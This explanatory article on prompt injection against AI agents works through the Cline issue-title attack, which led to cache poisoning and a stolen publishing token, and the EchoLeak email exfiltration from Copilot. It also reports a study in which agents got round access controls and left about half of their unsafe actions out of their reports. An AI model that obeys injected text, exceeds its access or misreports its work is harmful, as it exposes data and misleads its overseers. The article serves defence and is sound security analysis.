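# AI agents that read prompts in unintended ways, and the security risk this creates

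## How text becomes action in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps using ordinary software tools, such as a search function, an email account, a file editor, or a command line. An agent that misreads a sentence may delete a file or send a confidential document to a stranger, while a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

Misreadings of this kind have become a topic in computer security because an agent works from text by many authors. The developer and the user write some of it. The rest comes from web pages, emails, shared documents and chat messages, whose authors may have no right to direct the agent. An agent may carry out a sentence from a web page as if it were an order, obey a person who has no authority over it, or take its user's request as permission for far more than the user meant.

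### One cycle of an agent

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, describes a conversation with a language model as one long document that grows as the user and the model take turns, with the user adding some text and the model adding whatever fits next. Before each step, the model reads what engineers call the context window, a single stream of text containing instructions, messages, documents and the results of earlier actions.

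Suppose a company builds an assistant for its recruiters, with one tool that opens an applicant's file, one that records a score and one that sends email. The developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe the job. A recruiter then asks for a score for a new applicant. What follows is a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, sets out in roughly this order:

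1. The software around the model puts the system prompt, a description of each tool and the recruiter's request into the context window, and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here it names the file-opening tool and the applicant.
3. The surrounding software reads the call and runs the operation. The model itself runs nothing.
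4. The software adds the result, in this case the full text of the CV, to everything that came before, and sends the whole back to the model.
5. The model continues from the longer text, either with another tool call, which the software runs in turn, or with a final answer, which ends the loop.

The CV enters at step 4, after the developer has finished writing and the recruiter has made the request. Anthropic's format puts it in a labelled block inside the same type of message that carries the user's own words. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so one request can trigger several searches before the developer's application receives anything.

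Many agents also carry text from one conversation to the next. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that keeps an agent's operating instructions and user profile in a set of files. The framework inserts those files into the context window on every turn, and the agent can edit them, including its own instructions. A sentence added to one of the files therefore appears in the agent's context on every later turn until someone removes it.

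In an ordinary recruitment program, by contrast, the developer decides in advance which inputs can trigger which actions. Pressing a button marked "invite" sends an invitation, and nothing an applicant types in a CV can send one. Ordinary programs do sometimes treat data as commands. The best-known case is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to a database. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

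An agent's developer decides which tools are available and what form their inputs must take. The model chooses which tool to call and when, based on the whole conversation, so any sentence in the context window can help cause a call to any of these tools. David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

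### The confused deputy

Computer security recognised a closely related failure long before language models. Hardy (1988) named it in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing file.

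One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The user had no permission to access that file, but the compiler was licensed to write to it, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost its billing information. A program that is led to use its privileges for someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence it held, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. He considered the obvious fixes and found each inadequate. The compiler could not refuse all file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there, and a rule protecting the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct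 until the staff added the licence. Similarly, an agent that has summarised documents harmlessly for months can become unsafe when it gains an email tool.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and would write debugging output using the capability the user supplied. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

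A more familiar precaution is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes the rule from the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer and applies it to agents. At Tymshare, the rule would have protected the billing file by limiting the compiler to the statistics file. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still misuse the permissions it keeps.

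### Prompt injection and its indirect form

When the deputy is a language model, the usual way to confuse it is prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that makes it depart from its developer's or user's instructions. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* records that the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. On 11 September, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task when the passage to be translated contained an instruction to do something else. A warning in the prompt that the passage might contain such tricks did not prevent this. The software developer Simon Willison named the flaw "prompt injection" the next day.

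Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, noted that developers were already building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed. He named prompt injection after SQL injection and hoped for a similar fix, in which the model would receive instructions and data as separate inputs. By April 2023 he had added a note that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

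Goodside's demonstration was direct prompt injection, in which the person using the application types the injected text. This tends to harm whoever runs the application. Days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and members of the public soon got it to post threats. In indirect prompt injection, the injected text is in content that the agent reads while working, and whoever wrote it may never use the application.

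*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of indirect prompt injection. Earlier attacks had assumed that the user was malicious. The paper showed that an attacker could also place text where an application was likely to retrieve it, and so affect other people's sessions remotely. The researchers' targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat read the web page open in a user's browser, instructions on the page affected its behaviour even if the user could not see them. The researchers compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code.

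NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and in many cases harms the application's own user. Checking what users type does not catch instructions that an attacker has put in a web page.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. To correct this, Willison (2024) defined jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. Somebody who talks a chatbot into producing material that its maker forbids has jailbroken it, without involving a third party or an application that mixes up its sources. Usage is still unsettled. NIST discusses jailbreaks under direct prompt injection, while OpenAI's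 *Understanding prompt injections* reserves "prompt injection" for text from a third party, which excludes the direct form.

### A CV that contains an instruction

David C, the British agency's technical director for platforms research, illustrates the indirect form with a recruitment system. The developer's prompt tells a model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and the system then adds each candidate's CV as data. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to drop its task and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows that instruction, it approves the candidate without assessing the CV.

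Nothing in the system ensures that the model will treat the text after the scoring instruction as material to judge, or that its response will be a judgement, though the developer assumed both. The model received a single text containing an instruction to give a score and, further down, an instruction to give approval, and it produced a continuation. A recruiter who opens the CV is unlikely to notice the second instruction, because it is invisible on the page. Under David C's definition of prompt injection, part of the fault lies in the surrounding application, which treats the model's response as though a robust boundary had separated the request from the untrusted content.

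In Hardy's terms, the candidate had permission to submit a document but not to choose interviewees. The system had permission to choose interviewees and used it on the candidate's behalf.

The attack does not have to work every time. A developer can label the CV as information only, which may help, but *Agentic AI and Security* stresses that the label guarantees nothing, because a model's response to the same kind of text varies. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an injection against ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. It was disguised as routine office correspondence and succeeded in half of the test runs. OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories, more than blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions.

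The recruitment model can only give a score, so the damage is limited to the wrong person getting an interview. The assistant described earlier could also open files and send email, so the same misreading might expose other applicants' details. David C advises designers to assume the impact would be the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

### Three kinds of unintended reading

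In the CV example, the agent treated content as a command. It was given the text to work on, and the text's author had no authority to give instructions.

An agent can also treat a non-owner's request as authoritative. Shapira and colleagues define an agent's owner as the person who configures it and holds administrative control, and a non-owner as anyone who deals with it without that control. If a non-owner asks for a file, the agent may correctly read the message as a request but wrongly assume that the sender is entitled to make it. Shapira and colleagues attribute such errors to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. The agents they studied had only the system prompt and the conversation to rely on, and a displayed name in a chat does not prove authority. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking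 most urgently, most recently or most coercively.

The remaining kind happens without an outsider, when the agent reads its owner's legitimate request too broadly or loses part of it. In an engineering post on dangerous agent actions, Anthropic lists overeager behaviour and honest mistakes as causes separate from prompt injection. An honest mistake might be treating a shared resource as one set aside for testing. An instruction can get lost because context windows have a limited size. When one fills up, agent software condenses the earlier text into a summary, a process Willison describes as compaction. If the summary omits a restriction, that restriction no longer reaches the model.

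More than one kind of unintended reading can occur in a single incident. OpenAI warns that a very broad instruction, such as telling an agent to go through an inbox and do whatever is needed, makes it easier for hidden text in an email to mislead the model. With an instruction that broad, the agent can treat the hidden text's command as part of its task.

### When a wrong reading becomes a security problem

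Most misreadings are only errors. If a sentence planted in a web page makes an agent summarise the page badly, and the agent can only print the summary, the reader may lose little more than time. A misreading becomes a security problem when the agent has privileges that someone else can cause it to use, or that can do harm even if no one does.

OpenAI's engineers analyse attacks in terms of a source and a sink, both of which an attacker needs. The source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email it will read. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and hears invented complaints all day. The employer expects some of these complaints to succeed, so it has the payment system limit how much the worker can refund.

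In October 2025, Meta proposed a stricter test, the Agents Rule of Two, which Willison quotes and discusses in *Prompt injection*. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that processes untrustworthy inputs and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that any system that matters counts as sensitive, so an agent without access to sensitive systems could only change things of no consequence. Meta still replaced the word "safe" in its diagram with "lower risk".

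An agent can pass the Rule of Two, which is a test for injection, and still do damage on its owner's instructions alone. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine tasks and simulated ordinary faults, such as a missing file or an unavailable web page, with no attacker present. In 1,297 of 2,000 such runs (64.9%), the agent did something that the study classed as unsafe at medium or high severity while trying to finish the task. Some agents searched through unrelated files, and others got around access controls. A language model graded the runs against categories that the researchers had reviewed by hand, so the exact share depends partly on the model's judgement. The agents left about half of the unsafe behaviour out of their reports to the user.

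## The Cline incident, in which an agent took an issue title as a command

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had passed five million installs by early 2026. Its developers host the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or feature request. On 21 December 2025, they began using an AI agent to sort these issues. Less than two months later, someone outside the project published a version of Cline using a credential that the agent had probably helped to expose.

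Two first-hand accounts cover most of what happened. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes the flaw he discovered in late December, and Cline's *Post-mortem* gives the company's explanation.

### What the agent read and what it could do

The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service developers use to test code and publish releases through automated jobs called workflows, which are triggered by events in a project. Most workflows follow a fixed script, but this one started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue. The prompt gave Claude the role of first responder, then listed the issue's number, title and author.

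Cline's developers expected the title to be a short description for Claude to classify, much as the recruitment system was designed to treat a CV as material for scoring. But the workflow pasted the title straight into the prompt, so anyone who opened an issue could put an instruction there. In Khan's tests, Claude ran the command given in such a title on every attempt.

Anthropic's software for running Claude in workflows responds by default only to people who have permission to change the project's code. Cline switched this restriction off, so any GitHub user could start the agent. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), the software's documentation as it stood a month earlier, calls that setting a significant security risk, suitable only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. Cline's agent had a task about as modest as labelling, but it also had tools for editing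 files and searching the web, and a shell, which can run any command on the machine. Cline now calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### How a sorting task came within reach of release credentials

The agent ran on a temporary machine, and its GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The only secret it held directly was the key used to bill its use of Claude. Willison (2026) points out in *6th March 2026* that the workflow had no access to the credentials for publishing releases, which limited the damage an injection could do there. Those credentials were tokens, which work like passwords for uploading new versions, and they belonged to a separate workflow that published a test version of Cline every night.

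The two workflows shared a cache, which keeps files from one run so that later runs do not have to download them again. On GitHub, any workflow in a project can use the cache, even if its developer never set it up to do so. Someone who controlled the sorting agent's machine could therefore leave altered files there. The nightly workflow would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

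The nightly tokens also worked for ordinary releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie tokens to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and ordinary extensions under the same identity. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, both versions of Cline's command-line program belonged to one package. Cline's production release workflow required a maintainer's approval, and Khan found that it loaded nothing from the cache. Neither precaution helped, because anyone with a nightly token could publish without using that workflow.

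The agent was a confused deputy in the first step of this attack, when it used its shell on behalf of a stranger, but the later steps did not require a model.

### Khan's tests and the unknown actor's theft

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February, when he received only a ticket number. He made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. In its post-mortem, Cline confirms the 1 January report and accepts that it did not act until Khan went public, but it does not mention his later messages. The company called its response time unacceptable in a reply that Khan reproduces.

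Khan had tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's project, using his own Claude account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes him denying that he ran overt tests on the real project. But his copy was public, so other people could see the tests.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, by the security researcher Michael Bargury (2026), reports that an unknown account opened an issue on Cline's real project on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. Bargury found the issue in an archive of GitHub activity. Its title was modelled on Khan's tests, and the actor probably learned of the flaw from Khan's public copy of the project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places the exploitation eight days after the disclosure, which is correct for the unauthorised release but too late for the first attack.

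Khan also noticed unusual failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that someone had tampered with the cache. Bargury thinks the actor was probably a bug hunter, because the same account had probed a project that another company had set up for such testing, and because the release did so little. The evidence for the January attack is good, but the connection between that account and the February release is an inference. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that no one has publicly confirmed how the actor obtained the token.

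Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February. The next day, an anonymous emailer claimed to Khan to have working tokens for npm and one of the editor marketplaces, and Khan forwarded the claim to Cline. The company replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline says it checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because the exposed one wasn't listed there. Its post-mortem omits Khan's warning, but the company conceded in a message to him on 17 February that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully.

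### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a public vulnerability database's copy of the official advisory, the corrected version came out at 11:23 a.m. and the bad one was withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. Cline audited everything it had published since 21 December and found no other unauthorised version. The editor extensions, which most Cline users have, were unaffected.

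The actor had added one line to the package, an install script that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework described earlier. Accounts differ on whether this was malicious. Cline states that no malicious code reached any user and that OpenClaw poses no security risk, and the advisory rates the incident's severity as "low". But a second entry in the same database, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), is titled "Malicious code in cline".

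Security companies also disagreed about how serious the attack was. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), from the monitoring company StepSecurity, calls the script malicious and warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service through which an attacker could issue commands. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), from the security company Endor Labs, finds that this installation did not start the service and compares the attack to a prank. Plate's more specific finding supports Cline's view that the harm was small. Cline's wording describes OpenClaw fairly but understates the seriousness of the script. Without people's consent, the script installed an agent on their machines that could run commands, and the same line could have installed a program that steals passwords.

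The widely repeated figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity, and Cline gives no figure. Some coverage reported the downloads as computers, including LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a blog post under that headline. A download count can include repeat installations and automated build systems, so the number of affected people is unknown. The figure is at least plausible, because Plate counted 418,545 downloads of the package in the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Microsoft's threat researchers also saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

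### What the repairs changed

Cline removed the workflow, which ended the automation and ensured that no model would read the issue titles. None of its repairs changed how a model reads a title. The company says any future automation will be read-only and have no shell, which would limit what a misled agent could do.

The other repairs limited the damage later in the attack. Cline stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, so an attacker could no longer get from the sorting task to the tokens. Cline also revoked the tokens, which made stolen copies useless, though this took until 17 February for npm. It now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

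Cline also now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials, which each workflow run obtains for its own use. A credential copied in January would have expired by February. Plate found that Cline had enabled this method before the attack but, as far as the package's metadata shows, had not disabled the older tokens. The attacker used one of those tokens, so the important change was disabling them. Packages published by the newer method also carry a signed record of where they were built. Version 2.3.0 had none, which helped StepSecurity flag it 14 minutes after publication. Short-lived credentials would still not stop an attacker whose code was already running inside the release workflow, so Cline needed the change to the cache too.

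### Whether this was an ordinary configuration error

Khan and Cline agree that none of the individual techniques was new. There is a good case for treating the incident as a configuration error, since Anthropic had documented the risk of opening the agent to everyone. Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd* had also warned of prompt injection in workflows of this type on 4 December 2025, 17 days before Cline added its workflow, and reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were exposed.

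Several conventional controls would have stopped the attack or greatly reduced its effect. Khan and Snyk, a security company that partners with Cline, recommended most of those below.

| Control | What it would have prevented | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Let only trusted contributors start the agent | A stranger's title reaching the model | No automatic sorting of strangers' issues, which was the purpose of the agent |
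| Give the agent no shell or file-editing tools | The takeover of its machine | Wrong labels and misleading replies |
| Keep the cache out of release workflows | The step from the sorting task to the publishing tokens | Theft of the Claude key and misuse of the agent's machine |
| Publish nightly versions under a separate name with separate tokens | An unauthorised ordinary release | Risk to users of the nightly version |
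| Allow only short-lived publishing credentials | Use of a stolen token weeks later | Attacks from inside a release workflow while it runs |

The same error is common even among companies that build these agents. Wang, Hou and colleagues analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI for *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) and judged 496 of them exploitable by an outsider. Issue titles or descriptions were the entry point in 86.5% of these. The researchers relied on code analysis and manual review and did not attack the projects, so some flaws may be hard to exploit in practice. Their main example comes from OpenAI's Codex project, and another from an official Google template that Google has since fixed. Tenki, a company that sells code-review software, reports that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues also allowed anyone to start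 the agent, and that other projects copied it.

Wang and colleagues also examined 881 workflows in which outside text could influence a sensitive operation through a model. Only 41.1% had an effective guard, and most of those guards were built into the reusable software, since few projects had added their own. Safe defaults in that software would therefore probably prevent more incidents than better warnings would. Yet only 21 of the 1,033 reusable components they examined offered explicit control over who could start them.

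Limiting an agent's permissions also doesn't stop it from misreading text. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by running real workflows on temporary GitHub projects. The agents mostly reviewed pull requests, which are code changes that outsiders propose. All nine attacks in the comparison succeeded without defences, and five still succeeded when the researchers restricted the agents' tools. Four of the five needed no shell access because they only had to make the agent miss a flaw in the proposed code. The fifth ran up the project's bill for the model.

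The least burdensome combination of defences that the researchers recommend cut the number of successful attacks to two. This combination restricts tools, keeps the GitHub token off the machine's disk and removes certain text files from the proposed code before the agent starts. Adding a filter to exclude unfamiliar authors stopped the remaining two attacks, but the workflows then completed only three of five legitimate tasks, down from all five without defences. The researchers ran each attack five times, so they calculate that even one that always failed could have a true success rate as high as 43%.

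Newer models still need such controls. In the same study, six of nine models, including all three Claude models, resisted every attack the researchers placed in the text of an issue or pull request. But Khan's attack worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same generation as two of those three, so resisting a handful of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist one worded differently. Seven of the nine models also failed when the attack arrived in a configuration file added to the proposed code. The software around the model loaded that file as if the project's owner had written it, so the model could not determine who wrote it.

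Careful wording of the workflow's prompt has similar limits. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's text out of the developer's instructions, but the text still enters the context window when the agent fetches it. Wang and colleagues consider a warning in the prompt insufficient because the same model reads both the warning and the attack.

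### Keeping credentials away from agents that read public text

Isbarov and colleagues report that, by September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to the Anthropic software that Cline had used. Many projects want an agent to read what the public writes, so they need to ensure that a misled agent can do little harm.

An agent without a shell can still leak secrets. Microsoft (2026) found that the same Anthropic software could expose a workflow's secrets to someone who planted text in an issue, because its file-reading tool lacked the isolation that protected its shell. Anthropic fixed this in May 2026. An agent with read-only tools, like the one Cline now plans, could have had the same weakness if its machine held a secret and it could post replies.

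Microsoft recommends giving every token narrow permissions and following the Agents Rule of Two. Cline's case shows how easily a developer could misapply that rule. The sorting agent read untrusted text and could act on the outside world, but the only secret in its workflow was the key for Claude. A developer who looked only at that workflow might have decided the agent had no sensitive access worth worrying about, but it had such access through the cache, which the whole project shared.

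GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a workflow design that assumes the agent will misbehave. The agent runs in an isolated container and holds no secrets. A separate program adds the credential to its requests to the model, and another does the same for its tools. The agent cannot write to the project directly and can only queue changes. After it finishes, ordinary software checks the changes against limits the developer set, such as a maximum of three pull requests, and removes secrets and unwanted links.

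With such a design, a title like the one used against Cline might still lead the model to run a command, but there would be no credentials on the machine. This would not have been enough at Cline, because the publishing tokens were never on the agent's machine. The separation also has to cover anything the agent can write that a more privileged workflow later loads. GitHub accepts that isolation makes coding agents somewhat less useful, since they need broad access to a project's tools and files.

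GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes another control, which hides text from the agent based on the author's standing in the project and whether anyone has vetted the text. A maintainer could use it to keep a stranger's issue away from the agent until a trusted person had reviewed it, but that person would then be doing part of the work Cline had wanted to automate.

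## EchoLeak, in which an email could make an office assistant leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, answers questions by searching its user's emails, chats and files. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could get private data out of a company by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. It became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

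Cline's sorting agent exposed the project by running a command. Copilot could do much less. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, that Copilot could not even send an email by itself.

### How the email came to sit beside private documents

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up text related to a question and adds it to the model's context window. Suppose an employee asks for the latest news on a project. The software searches the emails and files that the employee can open and gives the model the passages that seem relevant, along with the question. Anyone who knows the employee's address can email them, so some of the passages may come from an outsider.

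In EchoLeak, the outsider's email contained hidden instructions meant for Copilot. The model followed them and put sensitive details from the rest of its context window into its answer. When the employee's program displayed the answer, it automatically sent a request containing those details to a server that the outsider controlled.

Aim called this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, although the employee did have to use Copilot. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the leak happens when the employee asks Copilot a question during ordinary work and the software retrieves the email. The employee never has to open the email or follow a link.

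Reddy and Gujral also understate the history when they describe earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical. On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of data-stealing attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that it could steal data without the user clicking anything, from an assistant that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

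### Severity, repair and the effect on customers

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Both ratings appear in GCVE (2025), a copy of the official record. Microsoft and the database agree on most points: an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by the user, and could seriously harm confidentiality.

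The gap arises because Microsoft, unlike the national database, rated the flaw as affecting resources beyond the component that contained it and as having a small effect on data integrity. Microsoft's rating seems better on the first point, since a flaw in how an assistant handled email exposed a company's documents and chats.

The data at risk included chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage services. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations exposed until recently.

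Microsoft took about five months to repair the flaw. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw like this, and attributed it partly to the time Microsoft needed to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

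Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected. Microsoft also said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Gruss knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer, and three days after the disclosure the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the official record.

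All of this evidence suggests that no data was stolen, but it depends heavily on what Microsoft could see from its servers. A victim would have had little to report, because Copilot's answer hid the email's role and the user would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. EchoLeak is therefore best described as a working attack on a real product, with no known theft.

### A leak made of intended functions

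The attack needed Copilot to read an email, combine it with other material and display an answer, all of which Microsoft built it to do. For example, an employee who asks for a summary of a negotiation wants Copilot to read the other side's emails, compare them with internal notes and show the result.

That makes the flaw harder to remove than the one at Cline, where the developers could take away the agent's shell access and still have it sort issues. Copilot was a confused deputy with only its user's ordinary reading rights, so it had no comparable excess power to remove. The permission system worked as designed but did not help. It confirmed that the employee was entitled to open the file, but did not check whose text had caused Copilot to use it or where the contents would go next.

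Leaks of this type are also hard to notice. Microsoft (2026) describes an example in which an analyst gives an invoice task to an agent made with Copilot Studio, its product for building custom assistants. The agent uses an outside service to check the data. Someone has hidden instructions in the service's description, which the model reads to learn how to use it. The agent follows them, collecting more financial records than the task requires and sending them to the service in what looks like a normal request. The analyst receives a plausible answer, and the default settings may not trigger an alert.

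Every action in that example was, in Microsoft's words, "within its normal operating parameters", so monitoring software that checks for forbidden actions would find none. It would have to detect that the task did not need those records, which requires knowing what the analyst wanted.

Aim's researchers called the problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside an organisation leads a model to use privileged data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes their principle that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Taken literally, this would rule out much useful work, such as using an internal price list to answer a customer's email. A more workable rule is that the employee's request, not the email, should decide which documents Copilot uses and where the result may go. Information-flow control is meant to enforce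 this rule, and one such design, CaMeL, does so outside the model.

### The layers of protection that failed

Microsoft had anticipated prompt injection, and Copilot had several defences against it. Reddy and Gujral identify three that failed:

- an input classifier, which examined incoming text for signs of injected instructions
- an output filter, which removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers
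- a content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which a browser may load material for a given application

These defences acted before the model read the email, after it wrote the answer, and as the program displayed that answer. None limited what the email could influence while the model was working. Once the email had passed the classifier, it shared a context window with the employee's documents, which Reddy and Gujral consider a breach of least privilege in itself.

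The layers did make the attack harder. Gruss told Goldman that Aim's team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Gruss also said that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers attackers so many openings. Three months of specialist work would deter a casual attacker, but probably not one who wanted a large company's files, particularly when the same method would then have worked against most other customers.

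### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out a simple test for this kind of theft. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

1. access to private data
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
3. a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

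Willison doubts that a warning in the developer's prompt will work every time, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. He is equally suspicious of products that promise to catch "95% of attacks", a rate that would be unacceptable in web security. The test is therefore based on the assumption that an injection will sometimes succeed, and covers what the agent could then do.

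Willison lists 14 earlier cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Slack and others. One of them, from August 2024, involved an earlier version of Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. After such a fix, the model could still follow an outsider's instructions but had no known way to send anything out.

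That approach depends on one company controlling the whole product. Willison was more worried about people who assemble their own agents with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Someone might combine an email tool from one supplier with a browsing tool from another and complete the trifecta without either supplier knowing. GitHub's official MCP server completed it on its own, because it could read public issues written by strangers, access private code and create public pull requests.

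### What Copilot would lose without each element

If Copilot could not search its user's mail, chats and files, an outsider's email could not make it leak them. Copilot could still explain a spreadsheet formula or polish a paragraph that the user pasted in, but it could not find last month's contract or summarise a meeting. Tasks like these are the main reason for putting an assistant inside office software. An administrator could instead exclude only the most sensitive folders, which would limit the loss from a leak but leave the rest of the data exposed.

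Copilot could ignore everything from outside the company. Reddy and Gujral recommend never putting an outside email in the same prompt as internal documents, and they report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. They accept that Copilot might then miss relevant information. A sales team would lose summaries of customers' messages, and a purchasing department would lose comparisons of suppliers' offers. The separation would also be hard to maintain, because employees forward emails, save attachments and copy text from websites into their own documents.

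A less drastic option is to use two separate sessions, one that reads outside mail and one that searches internal files. Employees could still get most summaries, but the assistant could no longer do tasks that need both, such as using the company's records to draft a reply to a client.

Microsoft could restrict Copilot's outward communication by limiting it to plain text, without links, remote images or web access. For an assistant that mainly works on a company's own documents, this is the smallest sacrifice of the three, which helps explain why vendors usually choose it. Microsoft has adopted part of this restriction. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content.

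It is difficult to find every route by which data can leak. Willison considers the possibilities almost limitless, since any web request, loaded image or clickable link can carry data. Copilot's content security policy was meant to prevent such leaks, but it failed.

Later flaws suggest that researchers are still finding new ways to make Copilot leak data. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which the security company Varonis combined prompt injection with conventional web flaws to reach emails and authentication codes. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* lists the flaw as fully mitigated, again with nothing for users to do. Microsoft patched another leak that Varonis had found in August, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Both attacks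 used a specially made link instead of an email, so the victim probably had to open the link.

### Azure DevOps and the permissions of a developer

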